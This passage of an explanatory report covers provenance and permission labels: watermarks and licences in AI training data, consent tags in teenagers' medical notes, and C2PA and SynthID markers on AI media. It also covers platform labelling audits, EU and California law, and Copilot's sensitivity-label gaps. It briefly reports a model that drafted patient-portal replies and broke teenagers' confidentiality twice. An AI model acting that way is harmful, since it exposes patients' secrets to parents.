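Visible watermarks are much more common. Lee's team checked 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106, which puts the share in the whole dataset between 9% and 13%. A watermark is part of the picture, so it survives when a website deletes the metadata. But it usually shows only who claims the image, not which uses they allow.

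The researchers also read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, which account for about 45% of the sample. About 60% of the images from those domains came from sites whose terms forbid scraping (automated bulk copying). Almost none of these terms mention AI. A third of the images came from domains that limit use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes.

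Almost half of the CommonPool images from the top 50 domains sit on the servers of hosting and delivery companies such as Amazon, whose terms don't reflect what the photographer's own website allows. CommonPool records the address of the image file but not of the page where it appeared, so its users can't look up the photographer's terms. Lee and colleagues recommend that curators include the page address in future.

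### Why a good watermark detector failed on web images

A developer who wanted to exclude watermarked images would need software to find them. Lee's team tested four models, including a version of the image-recognition model YOLOv8 that its developer had trained to spot watermarks. Its F1 score was 96.7 on a standard test set but only 46.8 on the 955 web images.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged images that really have a watermark, and recall is the share of watermarked images that the detector flags. The formula is:

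F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is low if either precision or recall is low. The detector flagged 129 of the web images, but only 55 of them had a watermark, so its precision was 43%. It missed the other 51 watermarked images, so its recall was 52%.

A small part of the drop in the detector's F1 score comes from watermarks being rarer in the web images. Only 11% of those images had one, compared with half of the standard set, and a detector with the same error rates has lower precision when fewer images have watermarks. If its error rates had stayed the same, its F1 score on the web images would still have been about 89.

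The rest of the fall came from higher error rates. The detector wrongly flagged 8.7% of clean web images, up from 2.5%, and the researchers found that ordinary text often caused these errors. It also missed 48% of the watermarks, up from 4%. The standard set consists of images with and without a random watermark, so real watermarks may look different from the ones it contains.

The detector was right about 87% of the web images, but a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 89%. The best F1 score on these images was 54.8, achieved by a model designed to read text. Larger current models may do better, but running one on billions of images would cost far more.

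LAION-5B, an earlier dataset that overlaps with CommonPool, comes with a model's estimates of how likely each image is to have a watermark. Lee's team checked 1,308 of its images by hand. At the usual threshold, about two thirds of the flagged images had no watermark, and the estimates missed nearly half of the watermarked images. A developer who filtered the dataset using these estimates might reasonably, but wrongly, believe that the watermarked images were gone.

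### Missing and wrong licences on datasets

Dataset creators state their terms in a licence, but developers often see only what a hosting site displays. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets used to fine-tune language models and compared them with the listings on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. Depending on the site, 69% to 72% of the listings gave no licence. After a careful search, they still found no licence for 31% of the datasets. Of the 1,289 datasets without a licence on Hugging Face, 894 had one elsewhere.

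The consequences were worst for creators who had set limits. The researchers classed 432 datasets as restricted to non-commercial or academic use. Hugging Face listed 217 of these without a licence, 122 as open to commercial use, and 93 (22%) with a restriction. In terms of the formula in the first section, 50% of the restricted datasets had a licence label, and 43% of those labels showed a restriction.

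Mahari's team thinks contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for the licence on its data. The team also counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, although lawyers dispute whether those terms bind people who didn't generate the data themselves. A narrower definition of "non-commercial licence" would change the team's figures.

Missing licences were common before the rush to train language models, and they still are. According to *Google Dataset Search by the Numbers* (2020), only 34% of the datasets in Google's dataset search engine had any licence information. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 74.7% of datasets and 65% of models on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag.

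A licence can come from someone with no right to grant it. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

### Following a licence from dataset to application

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 converts sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings. Its publisher lists 21 training datasets. Three have share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts the data to release the result on the same terms. Another nine have no licence, so their creators keep all rights by default.

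The publisher released the model under Apache-2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use and has no share-alike condition. Jewitt and colleagues found 1,656 applications on GitHub that use the model. A developer who checks the model's licence sees only "Apache-2.0" and has to look up the 21 datasets one by one to find the share-alike terms.

The Apache licence requires people who redistribute the model to include the licence text, but Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that the model's repository lacks the full text. A developer who wants to comply has to find it somewhere else.

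*Don't Trust the Label* traces 232,270 chains that each link a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, permissive terms reached the application in 95.1% of cases, but share-alike terms did so in only 739 of 15,678 chains (4.7%). No type of licence with stronger conditions had its terms reach the application in more than 7% of cases.

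Different licences disappear at different steps. Licences written for machine learning, which may forbid uses such as surveillance, carried over from dataset to model 55.8% of the time but from model to application only 4.2% of the time. Of 321 licensed applications that use StarCoder, a model for writing code, 314 dropped its machine learning licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader audit, found that 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

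Developers probably preserve permissive licences less carefully than the gap between permissive and restrictive licences suggests. Many would have chosen a permissive licence for their own software, so the labels can match even if nobody looked at the dataset's terms. A dropped licence isn't always a breach. Courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences when companies distribute software, but they haven't settled whether a training dataset's licence applies to the trained model.

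The chains also cover only models whose publishers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, so licences can't be traced this way for the rest.

The design of the hosting sites may explain some of the neglect. GitHub users usually put the licence in a file next to the code, while Hugging Face users usually enter its name in a metadata field. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked permissively licensed items for the full licence text and a copyright notice. They found both in 74.2% of GitHub applications, but in only 3.2% of models and 2.3% of datasets on Hugging Face. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers, including Google and Microsoft, had both.

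### Consent tags in patient records

Medical records need finer labels than datasets do, because a patient may want a new specialist to see an asthma diagnosis but not a psychiatric history in the same file. Data Segmentation for Privacy (DS4P), a standard from the health data organisation HL7, lets software tag a whole document, one section or a single entry. The tag can record how confidential the information is and how to handle it, such as not passing it on without the patient's consent. The receiving system should compare the tag with the user's role and the patient's choices before it displays the entry.

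*Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* describes a proposal to let patients close off a few fixed categories of their records, such as mental or reproductive health. Clinicians and researchers would need further consent to open them, though doctors could override the block in an emergency. Software would still scan the whole record for dangerous drug interactions, but a warning about a drug the doctor can't see would reveal some of the blocked information.

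A prescription for an antidepressant can reveal a patient's condition, so tagging only the diagnosis as sensitive isn't enough. Somebody has to decide which drugs, tests and referrals belong to each sensitive category. HL7 has a standard list of these categories, which *Physicians' Perspectives on HL7 Information Policy Sensitive Value Set* tests with physicians. The paper also reports that patients want this kind of control, partly because they fear stigma.

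*Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent* calls data segmentation technically feasible but notes that it has received little support in the United States. When the federal regulator of health software expanded the data that certified systems must handle, some commenters asked it to require segmentation. According to *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, the regulator declined to adopt new standards for sensitive data and pointed to existing support for privacy labels. It did require software to support a patient's right to request a restriction. A hospital can therefore have software that supports privacy labels without its staff ever using them.

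### Finding confidential details in teenagers' notes

Doctors who treat teenagers already use a simpler label. US law requires health systems to release records electronically without delay, and parents can often read their child's record through their own account. But in California, patients aged 12 and over can generally get care for mental health, sexual health and substance use without involving their parents. Doctors can put details of this care in a separate confidential note that parents can't see. If they use the ordinary note instead, the software has no label to act on.

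*The Prevalence of Confidential Content in Adolescent Progress Notes* reports that five trained physicians reviewed 1,200 ordinary notes from Stanford's children's health network and found confidential information in 255 (21%). The notes date from 2016 to 2019, before the release rule took effect and before Stanford introduced a special note type for teenagers, so the current rate may be lower. In 38% of the 255 notes, the only confidential content was a denial, such as a patient saying they didn't use drugs, which not everyone would count as confidential.

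The physicians often disagreed with each other. Their kappa score was 0.50 overall and only 0.21 for mental health (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). Any test of a model on these notes therefore relies on an answer key that trained experts would partly dispute.

Stanford researchers have tried two ways of finding such notes automatically. *A Natural Language Processing Model to Identify Confidential Content* describes a classifier trained on the reviewed notes. It estimates how likely each run of ten words is to be confidential, and a second model combines those estimates into one score for the whole note. In *Evaluation of a Large Language Model to Identify Confidential Content*, Rabbani, Brown and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 definitions and examples of confidential content and asked it to label each note and quote the relevant words.

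| | Trained classifier | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes tested | 240, from May 2022 | 300, from 2016 to 2019 |
| Notes with confidential content | 53 | 91 |
| Confidential notes it flagged (sensitivity) | 53% | 97% |
| Other notes it correctly left alone (specificity) | 91% | 18% |
| Flagged notes that were confidential | 60% | 34% |

The classifier missed almost half of the confidential notes. GPT-3.5 missed only three, but it flagged 260 of the 300 notes. Only 34% of its flags were correct, barely better than the 30% it would have achieved by flagging every note. Of the 306 GPT-3.5 quotations that the researchers checked, only 40 matched the original note.

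GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and later models have done better on a related problem. *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access* (Liang, Vedak and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that parents or guardians use 64% to 76% of teenagers' own accounts. In those cases the software correctly shows a confidential note only to the teenager's account, but the parent still reads it. Liang's team used GPT-4 to detect messages that guardians had written from these accounts. HealthDay's *AI Can Identify Guardian Authorship of Messages in Teen Patient Portal* (2024) reports a sensitivity of 98.1% and a specificity of 88.4% on 2,088 messages. This is probably an easier task, since a parent may write "my son" in the first line.

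Recognising the writer doesn't guarantee a safe reply. Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies but also broke confidentiality* (2024) reports on another Stanford test, in which a model drafted answers to messages sent through teenagers' patient portals. The model recognised 76% of the messages from parents or guardians and broke confidentiality twice.

Newer models may also find things that the human reviewers missed. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) tested language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service, in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifying details. The models found others that the annotators had missed. Identifying details differ from a teenager's secrets, but the result suggests that some apparent false alarms in such studies may be correct.

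Stanford used its classifier for a more modest task that suited its error rates, screening 264 notes from one clinic. It flagged 60, 29 of them from one clinician. A reviewer read that clinician's 20 highest-scoring notes and found that the cause was an automated phrase that often copied the patient's tobacco history into the ordinary note.

### Would automatic capture repair these fields?

Software could fill in many of these labels when someone creates the item. A camera can write its owner's name into every photograph, and a training program could record which datasets it loaded. A clinic's template could put answers about drug use in the confidential note. But the tobacco phrase at Stanford was also automatic, and it put sensitive information where parents might see it.

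In a hospital project described in *Improving Confidential Care*, Skrzypcak, Bauer and McFadden added help text to a note template. The text reminded clinicians, as they wrote, to put teenagers' sexual history and substance use in a confidential note. Clinicians then used confidential notes more often and recorded less of this information in ordinary ones. Unapproved content in the confidential notes fell from 90.7% to 54.9%, a large improvement but still a high rate. The project also included staff training, so the help text may not account for all of the improvement.

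A better test would randomly assign some people to have licence data captured automatically, and would measure more than how many fields they fill in. Hugging Face, for example, could show the licences of the declared training datasets on a random half of new model pages. Reviewers would compare those licences with the creators' own terms, then check whether restrictive terms reached applications more often than they do now, which is under 7% of the time. Formats for recording the whole chain already exist, but Jewitt and colleagues report that nothing fills them in automatically.

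The accuracy check is essential because software can copy a wrong licence as easily as a right one. If software had filled in every licence missing from Hugging Face in the 2023 audit and the labels had stayed 43% accurate, the share of restricted datasets labelled as restricted would have risen from 22% to 43%. If accuracy had fallen to 22%, that share would have stayed at 22%, even though every dataset would have had a licence label.

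Researchers could upload photographs with completed copyright fields to popular websites and inspect the copies that later appear in web datasets. If most of the fields were missing, cameras that fill them in better would help little until the websites preserved them.

For medical notes, a hospital could randomly assign clinics to use a template that files sensitive answers automatically. Two or more reviewers, unaware of which clinics had it, would count secrets left in the ordinary notes and harmless details hidden in the confidential ones. They would need to read the full text of both, because a clinician might let the template file an answer correctly and then type the same information into the note that parents can read.

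## Provenance markers on AI-generated media

The largest image and video generators already write the label automatically, as the previous section considered for cameras and clinics. When someone makes a picture with ChatGPT, the software records that a model made it, which is a fact about the picture, so nobody has to guess anyone's wishes. Even under these favorable conditions, automation isn't enough to make the control work. In a test of five social media platforms in March 2026, the best showed viewers a label on two thirds of AI-generated posts, and the worst on one seventh.

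### How Content Credentials work

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded high street. If the generator supports Content Credentials, it takes three steps before it hands over the file:

1. It writes statements about the picture, such as the name of the tool and the fact that a trained model made the image.
2. It runs the picture's data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one pixel gives a completely different string. The calculation skips the space reserved for the record itself, because writing the record there would otherwise change the hash.
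3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key that only the company holds, and adds a certificate naming the company.

The resulting manifest is normally stored inside the image file. A viewer's software can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the manifest, check the signature with the company's public key, and look for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers. If someone edits the image in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest with a new hash and a reference to the first, so the file builds up a history.

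| What the software finds | What a viewer may conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A valid manifest from a trusted signer | The signer made these statements about exactly this file | Whether the statements are true |
| A manifest that doesn't match the file | The file or the record changed after signing | Whether the change was a harmless crop or a deception |
| No manifest | Nothing about where the file came from | Whether a camera, a person or a model made it |

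*Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, compares a picture's provenance record to a nutrition label because the record helps viewers judge the picture for themselves. A signed photograph of a real flood could still mislead people if somebody posts it with the wrong date.

A missing manifest is much more common and much easier to misread. The agencies warn that it shouldn't make a picture less trustworthy, since people may omit the information for privacy or because their equipment doesn't support it. They also expect that if Content Credentials become widespread, the public may start to suspect any picture without them. This would extend the "silence means refusal" rule from an earlier section to judgments about whether a picture is true, and it would mostly hurt people with old phones.

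Cameras can use the same format to show that footage is real. YouTube adds a "Captured with a camera" notice to a video if the recording device signed it and nobody has edited the sound or picture since. A video can easily lose the notice, for example when someone saves the file to a phone's photo album that doesn't support a recent version of the standard. YouTube therefore tells viewers that a missing notice doesn't mean somebody altered the video. A camera could also sign footage of a fake scene shown on a screen, and camera makers are trying to detect this.

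### Recovering a lost manifest

Ordinary handling often removes manifests. Platforms usually re-encode uploaded photographs to save space, and the new file may not include the metadata. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen. The standard's designers therefore added two ways to find a lost manifest, called soft bindings. The hash, by contrast, is a hard binding because it matches only one exact file.

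An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes to a picture that people can't see but a detector can recognise. The pattern can carry an identification number, which software uses to retrieve a stored copy of the picture's manifest from a database. Some watermarks work without a manifest. For example, a detector for SynthID, Google's watermark, can recognise that a picture came from a participating company's generator.

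Fingerprint lookup does not alter the image. Software calculates a compact description of how the image looks, then searches a database for a close match. The description is designed to stay almost the same when the image is resized or recompressed, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely if any part of the file changes.

The NSA and its partners call a manifest backed by both a watermark and a fingerprint a Durable Content Credential, and they cite experiments that recovered credentials even from printed pictures. But both methods need somebody to run a database and keep the manifest in it. Heavy cropping or compression can weaken a watermark, and a fingerprint can match the wrong picture, such as when two photographers shoot the same lighthouse from the same spot. The recovered manifest also contains the hash of the original file, which a recompressed copy won't match, so someone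 still has to compare the copy with the original to see whether anything important changed.

*Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) summarises an OpenAI help page, which says that supported images now carry both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. The page lists five reasons why one of OpenAI's files might show neither. It also warns that a positive result confirms where the file came from, but not whether it is accurate or in the right context.

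Text is harder to mark because it has no pixels to adjust and copying it strips the metadata. Ball reports that Anthropic has watermarked the text from Claude models launched since August 2, 2026, but has opened the text detector only to groups such as regulators, researchers and fact-checkers. A member of the public who receives a suspicious letter therefore can't check it with the detector. Google DeepMind's researchers have acknowledged that edited text can get past their SynthID text detector.

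### What happened when auditors posted AI-made files

In October 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran what it describes as the first audit of platforms' AI labels. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such material: Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts (33%). Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

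For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its manifest included the phrase "Created using Generative AI". They posted it on eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight dropped the manifest. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which was in the expanded description and labeled the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

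The test used only one clip, so it can't establish a failure rate. TikTok and LinkedIn had committed to labelling video, but Meta and Pinterest had said only that they would use the standard to label images. The test does show that the generator had attached the provenance marker, so the failures happened afterwards.

For its second audit, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms.

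| Platform | Share of AI-made posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The scores depend heavily on which generators the auditor chooses, so they are only a rough guide to progress.

### Where the label gets lost

The two platforms that tied at 67% failed for different reasons. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains the pattern. OpenAI and Google both put the information in a C2PA manifest, but they use different versions of the standard. Meta's generator writes it in a field of ordinary photo metadata that IPTC maintains. Each platform reads some of these formats and ignores others:

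| Generator | Where it writes the label | LinkedIn labels it? | Pinterest labels it? | Instagram labels it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA manifest, simpler form | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | C2PA manifest, more complex form | Yes | No | No |
| Meta AI | IPTC metadata field | No | Yes | Sometimes |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised output from two of the three companies. If Indicator posted roughly the same number of files from each company, that alone explains the 67%. In that case, the unlabelled third was the predictable result of two companies choosing incompatible formats, and a LinkedIn user would have seen no label on any picture from Meta's generator.

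It is hard to say who is at fault for such a mismatch. Indicator partly blames Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to its generator's output. IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of metadata and notes that Pinterest seems to be the only platform that looks for both.

Some failures clearly start with the generator. The Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added no Content Credentials, so clips from apps built on it had no manifest for platforms to read. Models from companies that haven't adopted the standard may not add them either.

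The upload path causes other labelling failures. Indicator found that whether a platform labelled a file depended partly on the device used to upload it. The same picture could therefore get different results when posted from a phone and from a laptop, presumably because the phone's software or the platform's app had re-encoded the file before its metadata was read.

Platforms are responsible for the rest. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the manifest but sometimes use it only internally and show users nothing. A platform can also read the manifest and display a label, then strip the manifest from the file. Its own users still see the label, but anyone who saves the picture and posts it elsewhere passes on a file with no manifest.

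Instagram's result is the most puzzling. IPTC's analysis suggests that Instagram ignores C2PA manifests and reads only the field that Meta's generator fills in. If a third of the 105 images came from Meta and all 15 labels went to those, Instagram labelled about 43% of the images that its parent company had made and marked in a format it reads. Differences between upload devices may explain some of the shortfall.

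### Labels on real photographs

Indicator posted only AI-made material, so its audits measured misses but not false alarms. The best-known false alarms date from May 2024, when Meta introduced a "Made with AI" tag. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024), the tag appeared on a street scene in Istanbul after someone used Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a speck of dust. Photographer Peter Yan asked the head of Instagram why a real photograph of Mount Fuji also had the tag.

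In the Istanbul case, the metadata may have been accurate. The photographer had used an AI tool, and the file recorded it. Meta's error was to label a photograph edited with AI as "Made with AI". IPTC's vocabulary has separate terms for an image made by a model and a photograph with AI-generated parts, but viewers can't see that distinction if a platform gives both the same label.

Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024 (Rijo, *AI disclosure label*, 2026). The new tag is harder to call false because it claims less. Viewers have to click on it to learn more, and they rarely do. *Labeling AI Content* (Meta, 2025) reports that Instagram users saw the tag more than a trillion times in 29 days of October 2024 and interacted with it more than 60 million times, or roughly 6 times per 100,000 views.

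Even a small error rate could affect many people at this scale. More than 330 million labelled items on Instagram had at least one such view in those 29 days. Meta did not say how many of the labels were wrong, but if 1% were, more than three million items had a misleading label.

Users complained again about Instagram's AI labels in September 2026. *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, 2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, describes users whose pictures were labelled "AI Content" after they removed the background in Canva, a design program. Instagram also left some AI-generated images unlabelled. Nobody outside Meta has established the cause, which could be badly read metadata or a detector that flags images too readily. The complaints can't be used to estimate how often labels are wrong, because people whose photographs were labelled correctly had no reason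 to complain.

### Asking creators, and checking on them

Platforms also ask the people who post to disclose their use of AI. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose realistic material that AI made or meaningfully changed, such as a tornado approaching a real city or a real person giving advice they never gave. Creators don't have to disclose a unicorn in a fantasy world or a beauty filter. If they repeatedly fail to disclose, YouTube can take down their videos or end their income from its partner programme.

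Creators nearly always know whether they used AI, but deciding whether a change was "meaningful" takes judgment. Kuipers (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, collected over 12,000 TikTok and YouTube Shorts videos with AI-related hashtags, then checked a sample by hand against each platform's rules. On TikTok, creators had applied most of the labels themselves, and many videos that needed a label didn't have one. YouTube labelled more often, but frequently labelled videos that its rules didn't cover.

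Kuipers searched TikTok for hashtags such as #aiart, so many of the creators were openly advertising their use of AI and still left out the official label. Carelessness or confusion therefore probably explains more of the missing labels than concealment does. People who wanted to pass off a fake as real would have avoided the hashtags, so the study can't measure how often they disclose. Labelled TikTok videos also had a higher median view count than unlabelled ones, which is some reassurance for creators who fear losing viewers, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

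Instagram has extended disclosure from posts to whole accounts. On August 31, 2026, it renamed its "AI creator" label to "AI-generated profile". Android Central's *Is it AI?* reports that Instagram will restrict profiles that should use the label but don't.

In May 2026, YouTube stopped relying entirely on creators to disclose AI use. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* explains that if a creator doesn't say whether a video uses AI and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic AI content, YouTube now adds the label itself. This uses the inference approach described earlier in the report as a backup when a declaration is missing. YouTube also moved the label for realistic AI content out of the description, and it now appears directly below long videos and on top of short ones.

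Creators can usually overrule the detector by answering "No" to the question about AI. This protects someone whose real footage looks artificial, but it also lets a dishonest creator remove a correct label, at least until a human reviewer applies one that the creator can't change. Creators also can't remove the label from videos made with YouTube's own AI tools or from those whose C2PA metadata shows that AI generated them entirely. YouTube's help page words the second exception more broadly, covering any content "containing C2PA metadata". Taken literally, that wording would mean that someone who had removed a speck of dust from real footage couldn't correct a wrong label.

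YouTube did not publish an error rate for its detector. When OpenAI released the Sora app in 2025, it said its internal tool could find the hidden markers in Sora's videos "with high accuracy". The Post quoted that statement without a figure and described commercial tools that look for telltale patterns as unreliable. The NSA and its partners expect detectors to keep having to adapt as generators improve.

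A laboratory figure would settle little, because a detector's accuracy can drop outside the lab. The score of the visible-watermark detector described in the previous section fell by half when researchers moved it from a standard test to ordinary web images. The number of creators who dispute a label wouldn't be a good substitute, because it would leave out AI-made videos that YouTube failed to label. YouTube could estimate rough rates of misses and false alarms by hiding the metadata on videos it already has and running the detector on them. It could use videos from its own generators, which are certainly AI-made, and signed, unedited camera footage, which is almost certainly real. This test would be of little help in judging how the detector handles videos from generators that YouTube doesn't own or footage that mixes real and AI-made material.

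### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't cover tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input, so removing a speck of dust from an image would probably be exempt.

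The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but the *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. That period ended on December 2. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announces a voluntary code that companies can follow to mark and label their output. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. If the European Commission and the EU's AI Board assess the code favourably, signatories may rely on it to show that they comply.

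A machine-readable mark doesn't inform anyone by itself. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". A company can fully obey Article 50(2) by marking a picture, yet a person who receives it in a group chat still learns nothing from the mark. Article 50(5) requires that people get the information clearly, at the latest when they first see the content. Ball cites an analysis which found that the Commission's draft guidelines treat the marking duty as met through detection tools, without explaining how a tool that people must seek out could inform them at that moment.

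The Act also requires those who use AI systems to make deepfakes to label them visibly, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. Kuipers found nothing in the AI Act or the EU's Digital Services Act that directly obliges platforms to label AI content.

California also began by regulating generators. Its AI Transparency Act, which exempts text, has applied since August 2, 2026, to companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, these companies must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer users an optional visible label and provide a free tool that checks whether a file came from their system. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

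Such a tool recognises only one company's output. Someone who wants to know whether the image of the flooded street is real would have to submit it to OpenAI, then Google, then every other company they could think of, and negative answers from all of them still wouldn't prove that a camera took it.

California has since extended the duties to large online platforms from January 1, 2027, and to camera and phone makers from 2028. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) describes the 2025 amendment that added them. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) contains the final wording for platforms, dated September 30, 2026. A large platform will have to detect provenance data in what people post, show clearly whether the data identifies the content as AI-generated, and let users inspect it. It must not knowingly remove the data where keeping it is technically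 feasible.

Another bill, SB 1000, would drop the million-user threshold, remove the optional visible label and replace the detection tool with a different kind of verification tool. As of August, the Assembly had not voted on it.

### Would a duty on generators be enough?

In the formula from the first section, a duty on generators raises the chance that someone sets the label, but that chance was already high for the largest companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta all marked most or all of the files in Indicator's second audit, yet viewers on Instagram saw labels on only 14% of them. A law requiring those companies to mark everything in their current formats would barely change the results.

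The word "interoperable" in Article 50(2) could have more effect if regulators read it as requiring formats that other companies' software can recognise. Meta might then have to add C2PA manifests, and Google might have to write its label in a form that Pinterest can read. The March test suggests that LinkedIn and Pinterest could then label nearly everything from the three companies without changing their own software. Instagram would gain less. If all three companies filled in the field it reads, and it recognised the same estimated 43% of their pictures, more than half would still be unlabelled.

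So a duty on generators can fix incompatible formats, but it can't make a platform display the provenance data it reads or keep a phone from re-encoding a file. California's lawmakers seem to agree. The legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) argues that duties on platforms and camera makers, combined with the existing law on generators, would allow "large-scale classification of content as either authentic or artificial".

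That goal is too ambitious because a third group would remain with no mark at all, including old photographs, screenshots, pictures from cameras without the feature, and the output of generators whose makers ignore the law. California requires platforms to look for provenance data, but not to judge files that have none. Platforms also don't have to act on data that doesn't follow a widely adopted standard, and a platform might argue that a company's private watermark doesn't follow one. Anyone planning to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no marks, so the law will probably be most useful for identifying pictures whose makers don't mind viewers knowing where they came from.

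Because the laws take effect at different times, an auditor could test how much each duty adds. Since December 2, the EU has required old and new generators to mark their output but hasn't directly required platforms to display the marks. California will require both marking and display from January 1. The auditor could post the same files from accounts in each place in December and again in the spring. If labelling rose in the EU as companies improved their marks, much of the increase would be due to the duty on generators. If it stayed flat until January and then rose in California, platforms were the obstacle. A platform may well change its software worldwide at once, in which case the auditor would learn more from the date of the change than from comparing the two places.

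The auditor should inspect every file before posting it, so that a mark missing at that stage is attributed to the generator. Posting each file from both a phone and a computer would help reveal marks lost during upload. A hundred posts for each combination of generator, device and platform would be enough to estimate a labelling rate to within about ten percentage points. The files should include output from small companies and from models that people run on their own computers, as well as from the three that Indicator tested.

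An audit should also include real photographs, some unedited and some with a background or a speck of dust removed. Without these, a platform could get a perfect score by labelling everything. Finally, the auditor should download each picture from one platform and post it on another, because viewers often see reposted copies, and neither Indicator nor the Post reported testing what happens to the label when a picture is reposted.

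## Sensitivity labels and tool annotations inside organisations

Inside organisations, staff often leave sensitivity labels off, and in early 2026 Microsoft's software ignored some labels that were correct. These failures happen even though labels should work better in an office than on the open web. One employer directs both the staff who write the labels and the administrator who decides what software does with them, and it often buys all that software from one vendor. On social media, a label has to pass between companies that may have little reason to cooperate.

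### How Copilot should skip a labelled file

Suppose a company labels a plan to close one of its factories "Confidential". An administrator uses Microsoft Purview, a set of data protection tools, to write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that names this label. Under this type of rule, described in the first section, Copilot should leave the plan's content out of its answer when someone asks about the factory.

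The policy also switches off Copilot in Word when somebody opens the plan there. But Microsoft notes that Copilot may still list a blocked file among its sources, so a revealing title could give away the closure. The same thing can happen with emails. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a test in which the author sent a "Confidential" message about a fictitious Project Bunny and then asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content, which confirmed that the project existed.

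The protection also has gaps that few employees would know about. This is how a policy that names only "Confidential" treats different items:

| Item | Does the policy keep the content out of Copilot's answers? |
|---|---|
| The plan, labelled "Confidential" and stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system | Yes |
| The same plan, labelled "Internal" by mistake | No |
| The same plan with no label | No |
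| A "Confidential" email from December 2024 | No, the policy covers only emails sent since January 1, 2025 |
| A calendar invitation to discuss the closure | No, the policy doesn't cover invitations |

Until 2026, the policy also missed labelled files on an employee's own laptop. The label was inside the file, but Copilot's software looked it up using the file's SharePoint or OneDrive address, which a local file doesn't have. In February, Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that Word, Excel and PowerPoint would pass the label on directly, so the policy would apply wherever the file was stored. Microsoft planned to finish the change by May, but revised the timeline again in June.

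### Unlabelled files that too many people can open

The salary spreadsheet in the first section had no label, so only the folder's permissions protected it, and somebody had shared the folder too widely. A label would have kept it out of Copilot's answers, but employees could still have found it by browsing. Correcting the sharing settings would have solved both problems, if somebody had noticed the mistake. An administrator can also use Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a whole SharePoint site from Copilot whether or not its files have labels, but this makes Copilot less useful to the people who work on that site. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) points out that it also doesn't protect sensitive files on sites the administrator hasn't restricted.

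### How often staff leave markings off

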